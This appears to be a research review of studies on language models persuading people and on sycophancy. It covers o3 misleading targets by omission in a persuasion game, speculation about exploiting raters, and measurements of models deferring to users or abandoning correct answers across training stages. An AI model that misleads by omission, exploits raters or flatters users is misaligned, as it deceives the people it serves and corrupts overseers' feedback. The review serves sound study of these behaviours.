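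Suppose the target dislikes fast development, likes public trust, and currently favors proposal C, but the persuader wants it to choose A. If the persuader mentions that A will slow development and that C will speed it up, the target switches to A. If the persuader also mentions that B will slow development and raise public trust, the target chooses B and the persuader loses. To win, the persuader must therefore disclose two of the four missing facts and withhold others. The rules prevent false statements, so a persuader can mislead only by omission.

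The target was a program that always chose the best proposal given its preferences and the information it had. It answered questions about both truthfully but gave no information unless asked. In half of the games, the persuader could see the target's preferences and information on the screen. In the other half, the persuader had to ask.

The 124 human players won 29 percent of the games in which they had to ask about the target's mental state and 22 percent of those in which they were shown it. OpenAI's o1-preview won 78 percent when it was shown the target's mental state, but when it had to ask, it did not reliably beat the 10 percent that Moore and colleagues set as chance. It mostly didn't ask, and its first message revealed 2.3 facts on average, compared with 0.5 for the human players. The human players asked about everything they needed to know in about 40 percent of games, while the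 models Moore and colleagues tested did so in at most 23 percent.

Hints that the persuader might ask about preferences didn't solve this. But o1-preview won 60 percent of games after reading a transcript of a well-played one, and 80 percent when it had to choose on each turn between asking and disclosing. Each figure comes from only 20 games. These results resemble the effect of the reminder in SimpleToM, since the model could use information about the target once it was made to collect it.

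Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, repeated the game with o3, a newer OpenAI model, and then replaced the program with people. In one experiment, the targets were assigned preferences and earned a bonus for choosing well according to them. In the other, they had their own preferences, which the researchers had estimated from a survey. The table gives the percentage of games that each kind of persuader won.

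| Target | o3, had to ask | People, had to ask | o3, could see the target's mind | People, could see the target's mind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6 | 29 | 65 | 22 |
| Person with assigned preferences | 51 | 34 | 66 | 35 |
| Person with own preferences | 43 | 37 | 94 | 54 |

With human targets, o3 did at least as well as human persuaders, even when it knew nothing about the target in advance. Its lead was statistically significant only when it was shown the target's mental states. The samples are also small. Moore and colleagues excluded more than half of the games in both experiments with people, mostly because the target's first choice didn't fit the target's preferences, and the 94 percent figure is based on 18 games.

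o3 did not win by learning more about its targets. When it had to ask, it put fewer than one question per game to human targets about what they knew or wanted. It simply gave them more information, about five facts per game against 2.6 from human persuaders when the targets had their own preferences. People also made its job easier by volunteering what they cared about, which the program never did.

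People's mistakes were also not the main reason o3 won, at least when the preferences were assigned. Targets with assigned preferences almost never chose worse than the program would have with the same information, and in 19 percent of games they chose better. Targets with their own preferences are harder to assess because a persuader could change what they cared about. They accepted o3's proposal in 66 percent of games, while the program would have done so in 12 percent. The gap may reflect influence on their values, or just errors in the survey's estimate of those values.

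Moore and colleagues suggest that o3 may have learned to associate long, informative answers with reward, or that it may retrieve familiar arguments on a topic instead of fitting them to the listener. The first explanation would be a case of rater exploitation if raters had favored length over quality, but the experiments don't test why o3 gives long answers. The experiments do show that a model can be persuasive without working out what its listener believes, so poor results on theory-of-mind tests are only weak evidence that a model can't exploit its raters.

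### Showing a bias and exploiting one

Raters also misjudge answers because of cognitive biases, which are systematic departures from sound reasoning. One is anchoring, in which people who have just seen a high number tend to give higher estimates. A model *shows* anchoring if a number in the prompt shifts its own answer. It can *describe* anchoring if it can explain the effect, and *predict* it if it can forecast how far a number will shift people's estimates. It *exploits* anchoring if it puts a number in front of someone and gains from the shift, for example through a higher rating or a sale.

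A person or a model can have one of these abilities without the others. People can be easily anchored without ever having heard the word, and a psychology student who can define anchoring may still misjudge how large the effect will be in a new experiment. Exploitation doesn't require the other three, since feedback training can reinforce a trick the model couldn't explain.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) studied where models' biases come from. They measured 32 biases by comparing a model's answers to pairs of prompts. In the anchoring test, the neutral prompt asks what percentage to allocate to some purpose, while the other prompt first asks whether the model intends to allocate more than 74 percent. The bias score is the difference between the average answers, on a scale from -1 to 1.

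Itzhak and colleagues started with two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose makers had fine-tuned them on different sets of instructions and answers. They fine-tuned each model on its own instruction data and on the other's, repeating each combination three times with different random seeds, which change details such as the order of the examples. If the biases came from the instruction data, models fine-tuned on the same data should have similar scores, whereas if they came from pretraining, models that started from the same pretrained model should have similar scores.

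The seeds changed individual scores somewhat, but the overall patterns followed the pretrained model. On a standard measure of how well a grouping fits the data, which runs from -1 to 1, grouping the models by pretrained model scored 0.104, by instruction data 0.028, and at random 0.014. Pretraining therefore mattered more than instruction data, though 0.104 is still a loose fit. Versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned gave the same result.

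Before fine-tuning, OLMo scored almost exactly zero on a test of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true. After its original fine-tuning, it scored -0.32 on valid arguments, while T5 went from -0.03 to 0.50. When Itzhak and colleagues swapped the instruction data, most models kept the direction of bias associated with their pretrained model. Pretraining had apparently left a tendency that was nearly invisible until fine-tuning brought it out. A researcher who tested only the base model would have missed it, and could miss a tendency toward flattery in the same way.

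The two pretrained models differ in both architecture and training text, so the experiment can't show that the text was responsible. Itzhak and colleagues also used supervised fine-tuning in their own runs, so their results are not direct evidence of how feedback training changes a bias.

The experiment doesn't show that models exploit biases, because it measures only the models' own answers. No person reads those answers, and the models have nothing to gain from influencing anyone. If anything, a model that anchors easily is easier for a user to exploit. Its biases might still help it predict people. Base models in Psych-201, the collection of behavioral experiments described earlier, were better than assistants at predicting participants' answers, including mistaken ones. But predicting a mistake is different from causing it, and a model could do either without the other.

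### Whether models manipulate people unasked

In the MindGames and room-moving experiments, models influenced others because researchers told them to. Slater and colleagues note that their results are not evidence about when a model would be inclined to give someone a false belief. The models were better at producing true beliefs than false ones, which they call a positive signal for alignment. But this is weak evidence that the models were reluctant to mislead, because the human participants showed the same difference. False beliefs are also harder to produce, since the model has to control what a person doesn't see.

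MindGames offers a little more evidence, since the instructions set o3's goal but let it choose what to say. To win, o3 had to keep the target from learning facts that would have led it to a proposal it liked better. When o3 was told what the target knew and wanted, it did this in 65 percent of its games against the program. It was therefore not generally unwilling to mislead by omission, at least in a game whose rules allow it. When o3 had to ask the target for that information, it revealed too much, but it lacked the information it needed to decide what to hide.

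*Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) defines manipulation as covertly exploiting weaknesses in a person's decision-making. It lists three reasons why a model might produce persuasive or deceptive text: the model may have seen examples in pretraining, been rewarded for such text in fine-tuning, or been prompted to write it. The claim that models can easily exploit their raters depends on the first two, but an experiment that tells a model to persuade someone mostly measures the third.

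They also reserve the term "strategic deception" for deception that depends on instructions or rewards, which suggests a way to tell the explanations apart. Suppose a chatbot answers questions about phone plans. In one condition its instructions only ask it to help customers, in a second they mention that the company earns more from the expensive plan, and in a third they tell it to sell that plan by any means. If the chatbot opens with an inflated price as an anchor in all three conditions, the habit probably comes from training. If it does so in the second condition but not the first, it is responding to an incentive that nobody told it to pursue. If it does so only in the third, it is following instructions, and the result is little evidence of what it would do with a rater.

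Sycophancy is easier to test in this way than anchoring, because a user who states a mistaken opinion gives the model a chance to agree even though no one has told it to please them.

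## Sycophancy measured before and after feedback training

Most research on sycophancy tests finished assistants, which have been through every stage of training, so it can't show which stages produced the behavior. To identify those stages, researchers need versions that developers saved during training, and few companies release them.

The two relevant earlier versions are the base model, which shows what a model learns from ordinary text, and the model after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Feedback training normally starts from the SFT model, so that model's rate of flattery is the base rate in the claim's third step.

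### The dispute of 2022 and 2023

Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic ran the first well-known test in 2022. In their prompts, a user gives a short biography, states an opinion on politics, philosophy or language research, and asks the model to pick one of two answers. One user says that research into how language models reach their outputs is valuable, then asks whether most of it is on the wrong track. These questions have no agreed answer, so a model that ignored the biography would side with the user about half the time.

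Agreement rose with model size and was about as common with zero steps of RLHF as with many. Perez and colleagues thought this was worrying but perhaps expected, since the internet is full of discussions between people who share views.

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Synthetic Data Reduces Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, found that sycophancy also rose with size in Google's PaLM models. Agreement with users rose by 19.8 percent from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters, and by another 10.0 percent from 62 billion to 540 billion. When the researchers removed the biographies, the models no longer favored the answers users would have liked, which shows that the models had been responding to the stated opinions. The researchers suggest that larger models may be better at working out which option matches the user's view.

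They also tested versions of PaLM that Google had fine-tuned to follow instructions. This supervised training used no ratings, but it raised agreement with users in every model, by an average of 26.0 percent in the smallest. When the prompt included no user opinion, nearly all of these models rejected false sums such as 1 + 1 = 956446, but they tended to agree when a supposed mathematics professor endorsed the sum. ChatGPT and Google's Bard, which were finished assistants, showed no significant sycophancy in preliminary tests.

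OpenAI's base models gave a different result. The blogger nostalgebraist ran the language-research questions on them, first informally and then in a fuller analysis in August 2023. The base models sided with the user 48 to 57 percent of the time in the first run, and in the second, the original GPT-3 and its 2023 replacement both did so about 54 percent of the time. Two models that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, sided with the user 95 and 93 percent of the time. An earlier instruction-trained model, text-davinci-001, did so only 60 percent of the time, although OpenAI trained it with the same method as text-davinci-002. Further training could therefore raise agreement a lot or hardly at all, possibly depending on the feedback data.

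Readers suggested technical reasons for the conflict with Anthropic's result. Perez and colleagues had counted how often the agreeable answer was the more likely one, while nostalgebraist had averaged its probability. The two sets of prompts also ended slightly differently. Nostalgebraist tried both changes, and neither affected the results much.

A more serious doubt was whether Anthropic's "zero steps" model was really a base model. In earlier work, Anthropic had prepared models for RLHF by training them to respond as they had when shown fourteen sample conversations with a polite, helpful assistant. A model prepared this way might agree with users because the sample assistant was agreeable. Perez replied that his team had not used this step, and the paper describes the zero-step models as pretrained. Anthropic has not released those models, so outsiders can't check, but there is no evidence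 against his account.

The most likely remaining explanation is that the companies trained their models on different text. A base model continues a document, and whether the next speaker agrees depends on what kind of document the prompt resembles. Agreement is likely on a forum for like-minded people and much less likely in a debate transcript. If differences in training text are the explanation, base models may not share a single base rate of agreement.

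### Separating a claim's influence from the model's confidence

Researchers usually measure sycophancy by counting how often a model changes its answer. This count depends on how strongly the user's claim influences the model and how confident the model was beforehand.

Suppose a base model gives the right answer six times the probability of option B. The user then writes "I think the answer is B", which cuts that ratio by a factor of eight, so B becomes slightly more likely than the right answer. After further training, the same model gives the right answer a thousand times the probability of B. The user's remark now cuts the ratio by a factor of fifty, but the right answer is still twenty times as likely as B. If we counted only changed answers, the model would seem less sycophantic after training, although the remark now has far more influence on it.

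Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measure these quantities separately, using logarithms of the ratios. The "gap" is the initial lead of the model's own answer, and the "push" is how much the claim reduces that lead. In the example, the gap grows from 1.8 to 6.9 and the push from 2.1 to 3.9. The claimed option can become the model's answer only if the push is at least as large as the gap.

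The study covered 13 versions of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from the OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. Tülu 3 starts from the Llama 3.1 base model, so there were four base models. For OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, the study could also include the versions saved after supervised fine-tuning and after DPO, a form of feedback training.

The models answered multiple-choice questions from four collections, first as written and then with an added sentence favoring one option. The added sentences varied in who was speaking, how reliable that person was and how strongly they spoke. The researchers read the probability of each answer letter directly from the model. When they checked by letting the model continue, it almost always wrote the most probable letter.

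Later training made the models much more confident. It widened the typical gap between a model's first and second choice of answer about two- to twentyfold, depending on the model family and the questions, while accuracy usually rose by only a few points. Finished models therefore changed their answers less often than their base models when the claim came with the question, even though the claim shifted their preferences at least as much. The larger gap also makes a model less likely to correct a wrong answer when the user is right.

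### Following a claim in the question

A professor's statement already swayed every base model more than the same statement from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". To see whether later training changed such preferences, Yao and colleagues chose ten comparisons between kinds of sentence and checked whether each went in the same direction in the base model and the finished model trained from it. Across five model families and four question collections, the direction matched in 196 of 200 cases.

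The effect in base models was small, so this is weaker evidence than it looks that deference comes from pretraining. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" endorses nothing, yet it produced between half and all of the push that a professor's statement did. Merely mentioning a letter makes the model more likely to choose it. In base models, the professor's statement and the user's own opinion added only about one unit of push beyond this effect, enough to multiply the relative odds of the suggested answer by about 2.7.

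Later training changed this more in some model families than in others. In OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, a professor or user ended up two to four log-odds units above a bare mention, which multiplies the odds by about 7 to 55. The Llama 3.1 family mostly stayed where its base model had been. Models gave the unreliable stranger slightly less weight than a bare mention only after further training.

It's debatable whether any of this counts as flattery in a base model. A claim in a document is evidence about what the document will say next, so a text predictor would follow it even if there were nobody to please. The result that looks most like a social response is that a user who insisted swayed the models more than a professor who stated the answer, although insisting adds no evidence. But this depended partly on the format. When the researchers labeled the speakers as user and assistant in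 a plain-text prompt for OLMo 2's base model, the professor had more influence than the user.

Flattery also decreased with size when Yao and colleagues tested larger versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, up to 72 billion parameters, on one question collection. The user's advantage over the professor shrank in the larger Llama base model and reversed across the Qwen base models. The rise in agreement that Perez and Wei reported might suggest the opposite, but their tests asked for opinions, which have no correct answer for an expert to know.

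### Giving up an answer after an objection

The researchers also tested how the model responds when a user questions its answer. The user replies, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", without giving a reason or suggesting another answer.

The OLMo 2 base model could not be measured because it stopped replying with a letter. The other three base models mostly kept their correct answers. Even when their confidence was low, they seldom gave up more than 20 percent of them, except for Qwen2.5 on its least certain questions. They gave up almost none on the fifth of questions where each was most confident. The finished versions of these models gave up more than half of the correct answers they were least sure of, and between 6 and 52 percent of those they were surest of. This contrast did not hold on one set of two-option questions, where the base models kept their answers less reliably.

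This is the clearest case of a sycophantic behavior that later training adds, but it was already present after SFT, before any training on preferences. In Tülu 3, the SFT version abandoned its answers most often, and DPO reduced the rate. In OLMo 2, the rate rose through SFT, DPO and the final stage. So preference training does not always change the rate in the same direction, and the study can't show which part of each developer's procedure made the difference.

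Naming an alternative had a much stronger effect. When the user replied "I think the answer is B", the models that had gone through further training switched to the wrong option on 61 to 100 percent of the questions they had answered correctly. The same sentence placed before the question had changed 12 to 52 percent of their answers. Every OLMo 2 version after SFT changed all of its most confident answers, but Qwen2.5's finished model kept most of its most confident answers, a larger share than its base model kept.

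The base models varied here too. Mistral's base model gave up almost none of its surest answers, whereas Llama 3.1's gave up about half of its answers, no matter how sure it had been. The researchers therefore distinguish deference, moving toward a claim that comes with the question, from capitulation, dropping an answer once the user objects. Their case that capitulation comes from later training is strong when the user only objects and weaker when the user names another answer.

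The experiment also measures only the choice of one letter, after at most one objection, in models that don't reason before answering. A model might keep its answer after one objection but change it after several.

### Three training pipelines, stage by stage

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, used longer answers and a wider definition of sycophancy. They ran three existing benchmarks on SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers had released versions from each training stage.

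SycEval asks models mathematical and medical questions. When a model answers correctly, a second model invents a wrong answer and writes rebuttals arguing for it, and the score is the percentage of rebuttals after which the first model's answer becomes incorrect. The opinion test uses questions from Perez and colleagues, on which a score of 50 percent is neutral. ELEPHANT measures what its creators call social sycophancy, mostly in requests for advice. The reported score combines how often the model validates the user emotionally, avoids direct guidance and accepts the user's assumptions.

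The table gives Yang and colleagues' sycophancy scores in percent, where higher means more sycophantic. "Preference training" means DPO, or a related method in SmolLM3. The final versions of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 also went through reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check.

| Benchmark | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
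| SycEval | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

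Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine cases, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Models saved after SFT scored higher than their base models on the opinion test and ELEPHANT, often by 20 points or more, and lower on SycEval. In SmolLM3, however, SFT does not account for all of that change. Its developers first put the base model through "mid-training" on reasoning problems, a stage the table omits. After mid-training, the model scored 24.5 percent on SycEval and 96.1 percent on the opinion test. SFT then raised the SycEval score to 53.4 percent and lowered the opinion score to 91.8 percent. The researchers conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

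That conclusion fits the table, but some effects of preference training were larger than the averages show. OLMo 3's ELEPHANT score rose by only 4 points. On posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, however, emotional validation rose from 74.0 to 87.6 percent and avoidance of direct guidance from 65.8 to 83.9 percent, while acceptance of the writer's framing fell from 87.7 to 70.5 percent. Preference training made the model more comforting and less direct on these posts, but also more likely to question the writer's account. On opinion questions, SmolLM3 already sided with the user 91.8 percent of the time after SFT, so it could hardly have become much more agreeable.

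Two of the largest increases came from stages without human ratings. OLMo 3's opinion score rose by 11.7 points during the final stage, when programs checked its answers. SmolLM3's rose by 24.7 points during mid-training. Yang and colleagues don't explain either increase, but raters' mistakes in those stages can't have caused them.

On open-ended requests for advice, base models emotionally validated the user in 37 to 47 percent of their coherent replies, compared with 19 percent of the benchmark's human replies. After SFT, but before preference training, the models' rates were between 65 and 84 percent. Flattering replies are therefore already common when preference training begins, so it does not have to introduce them.

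The base-model figures are less certain because many replies weren't coherent. Yang and colleagues kept only 31 to 48 percent of the base models' replies to these requests, and those may differ from the rest. With all replies counted, the validation rates were 22 to 30 percent, only slightly above the human rate. Another test in the benchmark, which asked only whether a Reddit user was in the wrong, failed because each base model gave nearly every post the same label. OLMo 3's base model sided with 99.7 percent of the posters whom the forum had condemned, and SmolLM3's sided with 0.2 percent.

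### Why the results for base models differ

Yao and colleagues found that base models mostly keep their answers when a user objects, but based on the SycEval scores, the models appear to give up their answers 59 to 78 percent of the time. Much of this disagreement comes from differences between the tests.

All of the SycEval rebuttals name a wrong answer, so none is comparable to a bare "Are you sure?". The mildest only states what the answer should be, another claims expertise, a third gives an invented explanation, and the strongest cites a fictitious paper and quotes its abstract. Each rebuttal is tested both after the model's answer and as a note before the question. The tests with the note first, which make up half of the total, therefore measure something close to deference, which Yao and colleagues found in base models too.

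The prompts also hinted at a revision. Since a base model has no chat format, Yang and colleagues wrote out the question, the first answer and the rebuttal, then added the words "Revised Answer:" for the model to continue. A text predictor will naturally write a revision after that heading. In Yao and colleagues' test, the base model continued a conversation in the chat format of the finished model trained from it, with no such heading.

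Both studies tested the base model Llama 3.1 8B, the starting point for Tülu 3. In the multiple-choice test, it changed about half of its correct answers when the user named another option, and in SycEval it changed 59 percent. The similarity is partly luck, since the questions and scoring differ, but the two studies' results for the model seem to be much closer when the user's objection is similar.

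The fall in SycEval scores between the base and SFT versions comes entirely from the mathematics questions, so it does not show that the models became more resistant to users in general. Tülu 3's rate fell from 54.6 to 27.6 percent on mathematics questions but rose from 61.2 to 79.6 percent on medical ones. SmolLM3 showed the same split, and OLMo 3's rate on medical questions barely changed. Perhaps training after pretraining makes a model better at arithmetic, so that it can recognize a false sum, while a made-up medical explanation is harder to refute.

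Both studies found that DPO made Tülu 3 give up its answers less often. But it also raised agreement by 7.2 points in the opinion test. Raters, or the models that stand in for them, can evidently reward a model both for defending facts and for agreeing with opinions.

Three other 2026 studies reach conflicting conclusions about base models, according to Yao and colleagues:

- Prakhar Gupta and colleagues added cues to prompts for base and finished models from five families. They concluded that base models "barely cave" and that later training installs the weakness.
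- Genadi and colleagues found that base models with 3 to 4 billion parameters abandoned their answers about half the time after a bare challenge.
- Blank and colleagues found that giving in to similar challenges grows mainly during preference training.

Yao and colleagues think Gupta's result is compatible with theirs, because a base model can rank speakers consistently without changing many answers. This explanation isn't entirely satisfying, since their own base models changed more answers than the finished ones when the claim came with the question.

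Genadi's result is harder to explain, because it concerns the same kind of bare objection. Genadi's models were smaller and may have been less confident, but Yao and colleagues found that size had little effect on a base model's confidence, at least from 7 billion parameters upward. Blank's result fits OLMo 2, where the rate kept rising after SFT, better than it fits Tülu 3. The source of capitulation probably depends on the developer's procedure, and it's too early to say that base models generally resist objections.

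### Flattery inherited from other assistants

Comparing the stages assumes that human ratings enter only during feedback training. That was roughly true of InstructGPT, since people wrote most of the replies in its small SFT dataset. SFT datasets are now much larger. According to Yang and colleagues, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 each used 0.9 million to 2.2 million examples, and a sizable portion came from leading companies' models. Those models had already been trained on human preferences.

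A model can therefore learn the habits that raters rewarded in another model without any raters of its own. If ChatGPT learned to praise users' questions because raters liked it, and a developer fine-tunes a new model on ChatGPT's answers, the new model will praise questions after SFT. A stage-by-stage test would attribute the praise to SFT, although the habit began with raters. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't detect this influence. This weakens their argument that developers' choices of data may be more responsible than human preferences, because the developers may have chosen data that already reflected those preferences.

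Pretraining has a similar problem, because web pages collected since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 include chatbots' answers. A recent base model may therefore have learned flattery from assistants as well as from people. Neither stage-by-stage study measured how much chatbot text its base models were trained on. Nobody outside Meta can measure it for Llama 3.1, since Meta hasn't released the training text. The training texts for SmolLM3 and OLMo 3 are largely public, so researchers could estimate the amount there.

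Older models were trained before most of this contamination, but the evidence from them is mixed. Anthropic's and Google's base models from 2022 already agreed with users when the web contained few chatbot conversations, so ordinary text can produce some sycophancy by itself. OpenAI's base models from the same period showed almost none. The three newer base models agreed with users 67 to 78 percent of the time on the language-research questions where OpenAI's models had agreed at close to the chance rate. Contamination could explain this difference, but so could changes in the prompts and scoring.

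The evidence on SFT is also divided. In nostalgebraist's first run, davinci-instruct-beta, an early OpenAI model fine-tuned on human demonstrations, sided with users 53 percent of the time, hardly more than its base model's 49 percent. The newer models scored 80 to 90 percent on the same questions after SFT, much of it on machine-written answers. This suggests that they picked up sycophancy from answers written by other assistants. But in 2022, instruction tuning on data from before ChatGPT also made Google's PaLM models more agreeable. Wei and colleagues suspected that this data didn't teach the models to distinguish a user's opinions from a user's instructions.

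Wei and colleagues also reduced sycophancy by fine-tuning the PaLM models further on a small amount of data in which a claim's truth had nothing to do with the user's opinion. They first removed claims that the model couldn't judge correctly by itself. Agreement with users' opinions fell by 4.7 to 10.0 percent, and all but the smallest model stopped endorsing false sums. The training took about 20 minutes on 64 chips for the smallest model and 6 hours on 512 chips for the largest. SFT can evidently raise or lower sycophancy, depending on the examples.

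A cleaner test would start with a base model trained only on text from before late 2022 and fine-tune one copy on answers written by people and another on answers written by a current assistant. If only the second copy became much more sycophantic, the increase at SFT would come mostly from the current assistant's own feedback training. If both did, learning to act as an assistant would be enough to bring out sycophancy.

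## Flattery and attention-seeking in the text models learn from

Some base models side with users before anyone has rated their answers, and Yao and colleagues found that every base model they tested gave weight to a claim in the prompt. One possible source of this behavior is the large amount of online text that people wrote to win clicks, votes or sales. Such writers tend to repeat what works, so the web contains many examples of how to please and attract readers. If a model learns these techniques by predicting that text, feedback training only has to make the model use them more often.

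### How approval shapes training text

An advertisement for face cream tells readers they have earned a treat. A headline warns that a common kitchen habit is dangerous but doesn't name it, so that people click. On a forum, readers vote for comments they enjoy, and regular users learn to write more like them. Any of these techniques might help a chatbot win ratings, but only the advertisement uses flattery. A model that learned from headlines might end its answers with a teasing offer to say more, which tests for sycophancy wouldn't detect.

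Developers have also used votes to choose training text. In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on WebText, a collection of web pages linked in Reddit posts with at least three karma (roughly, upvotes minus downvotes). Karma was an easy-to-collect sign that people had found a page worth reading, but people upvote links that are useful or funny as well as links they agree with. GPT-3's training text included an enlarged version of WebText, yet the original GPT-3 hardly favored users' opinions in nostalgebraist's test. So a model can learn from a lot of text chosen by votes without becoming agreeable, at least about opinions.

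Newer collections rely more on classifiers, programs that sort pages by estimated quality. FineWeb-Edu keeps pages that its classifier rates as educational. DCLM-baseline keeps pages that resemble either examples written for training chatbots or high-scoring posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, so Reddit votes still have some influence on which pages are used for training. But these filters probably discard a lot of clickbait and advertising, so engagement-driven text may make up a smaller share of a recent model's training data than of the web.

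### An internal direction for sycophancy

Each layer of a language model represents every word it processes as a long list of numbers, called activations, which researchers can treat as a position in a space with thousands of dimensions. Suppose the list had only two numbers, and sycophantic replies averaged (3, 1) while honest ones averaged (1, 1). These averages differ only in the first number, so the "direction" for sycophancy runs along it. Researchers can measure how far any other text lies in that direction. They can also add the direction to the activations while the model writes, which is called steering, and check whether the output becomes more sycophantic.

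Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, looked for such directions in copies of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model saved during pretraining. Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers had them continue passages about a man named Alex. Some passages described Alex as compulsively eager to please, and others as proud of his honesty. Each ended with an unfinished sentence, such as one in which a friend asks Alex whether a business idea is brilliant. Another model scored the continuations, and the team kept the coherent ones that showed the intended trait. The direction was the difference between the model's average activations for the two groups.

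The method worked on a copy that had completed only 0.22 percent of pretraining, about 13 billion of 6 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). The direction may have existed earlier, since the method only works on a model that can already write coherent sentences. Steering along the directions found for sycophancy and three other traits changed the output 3 to 10 times as much as steering along random directions of the same size. Directions from early copies also worked on the finished chat model, though those from later copies worked better. The results were broadly similar for Apertus-8B, which was trained on different data.

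OLMo 3 had therefore learned to represent sycophancy long before anyone rated its answers. But this doesn't show that pretraining also taught it the habit of flattering. The researchers found a direction for evil just as early, and steering along it made the model's continuations malicious. Without steering, the fully pretrained model's continuations scored an average of 1.6 out of 100 for evil. Flattery could likewise be something the model can represent but seldom displays. A model could also learn the concept from text that disapproves of flattery, since it needs the concept to continue a novel that ridicules a flatterer.

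The early direction may not represent sycophancy precisely either. In one example, 0.34 percent of the way through pretraining, a manager asks Alex whether a new process, which is clearly no better, is an improvement. The steered model wrote about Alex's happy clients, who smiled at him and loved him. The scoring model gave this 79 out of 100 for sycophancy, but the passage is about being liked, not telling a manager what he wants to hear. The earliest direction was also only loosely similar to the final one, with a similarity of about 0.3, where 1 means identical.

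Even in the finished model, how strongly a direction can steer the model is a poor guide to how it behaves without steering. Steering OLMo 3 toward sycophancy had less effect after DPO than before it, but DPO slightly raised the model's scores for agreeing with opinions and for social sycophancy when Yang and colleagues tested it without steering.

Moskvoretskii and colleagues suggest that traits appear in an order that depends on how common and simple they are in pretraining text, with evil appearing early and humor late. If so, more flattery in the text might lead a model to form a direction for flattery sooner. But they did not count how often each trait occurs, and they leave identifying which data form the directions to future work.

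### Scoring the training text

Yang and colleagues examined the data itself. They built their direction from 450 of Perez and colleagues' opinion questions. The model read each question twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that agreed with the user and once by the letter of the other answer. The direction was the average difference between the model's activations at those two letters.

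They then ran samples of each model's training data through the finished model and measured how far each example lay along the direction. Zero is the average of all the sampled data for that model, so a negative score means less sycophantic than average, if the direction really measures sycophancy. Scores can't be compared between models. The last two rows show scores for pairs of human replies to Reddit posts, which Yang and colleagues included as an additional check.

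| Text | SmolLM3 | OLMo 3 | Tülu 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | -0.069 | -0.077 | -0.034 |
| Mid-training | +0.020 | -0.021 | none |
| SFT | +0.025 | +0.052 | +0.014 |
| Preference training | +0.025 | +0.066 | +0.001 |
| Reddit replies that users preferred | -0.114 | -0.155 | -0.142 |
| Reddit replies that users liked less | -0.120 | -0.165 | -0.149 |

Pretraining text scored lowest of the training stages in all three model families, and almost none of it reached the top 2.5 percent of sampled data. The four highest-scoring datasets in each family were supervised fine-tuning datasets. If the scores measure flattery, they are evidence against the idea that models learn it mainly from the web. The pretraining figure for Tülu 3 is based on public web and mathematics text because Llama 3.1's training text is unreleased.

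The highest-scoring datasets make that doubtful. OLMo 3's top two consist of Python programming exercises and school mathematics problems about invented characters. In a typical mathematics problem, a farmer named Mr. Johnson weighs his cows to check a news report. CoCoNot, which teaches models when to decline a request, ranked fourth for Tülu 3. Yang and colleagues observe that high-scoring examples tend to contain named people and cheerful words such as "pleased" and "glad", while low-scoring ones are drier. The direction may therefore be detecting a friendly tone, or the style of a chatbot's reply.

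Format seems to matter a great deal. OLMo 3's developers used FLAN, a collection of short language tasks, in both mid-training and SFT. It scored -0.032 in mid-training and +0.122 in SFT, a larger difference than the one between average pretraining text and average SFT data. The comparison isn't exact, because the samples may differ and Yang and colleagues score only the assistant's replies in chat data but every word of plain text. Still, it suggests that much of the gap between the stages reflects how the text is presented. The researchers attribute some of FLAN's high scores to its very short answers, which get extreme scores.

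The direction has other weaknesses. Models steered strongly along it tended to choose "Agree" even when siding with the user meant disagreeing. In open-ended replies, steering raised the sycophancy score from 23.0 to 49.5 out of 100 for SmolLM3 and from 21.5 to 41.8 for Tülu 3, but only from 27.2 to 28.0 for OLMo 3. All of these prompts asked for agreement, so the test can't distinguish flattery from a general tendency to say yes. The ranking of Tülu 3's datasets also changed almost completely when the researchers used the base model instead of the finished one. The researchers acknowledge that the scores don't establish what caused the models' behavior.

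Comparing pretraining sources avoids most of the format problem. For OLMo 3, general web pages averaged -0.081, lower than web pages about mathematics (-0.055) and scientific papers (-0.075), and only a little higher than Wikipedia (-0.096). If clickbait and advertising had made the web sycophantic, general pages should have scored higher than scientific papers, and they did not. This is only modest evidence against the engagement hypothesis, because it uses the same doubtful direction and averages could hide a small amount of very flattering text.

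A low average score for flattery in pretraining text doesn't rule out a large total exposure, and even a small proportion might be enough for models to learn it. Yang and colleagues argue that SFT matters more than preference training partly because it exposes the models to 7 to 43 times as many examples, and pretraining is larger still. If one document in two thousand were flattery, a sample of about 4,000 documents could easily miss it, yet it would come to about 3 billion tokens in OLMo 3's pretraining. The model's SFT data come to about 2 billion tokens over two passes, assuming 500 tokens per example. Volume isn't the only factor, though, because SFT comes later and trains the model on the kind of reply it will give.

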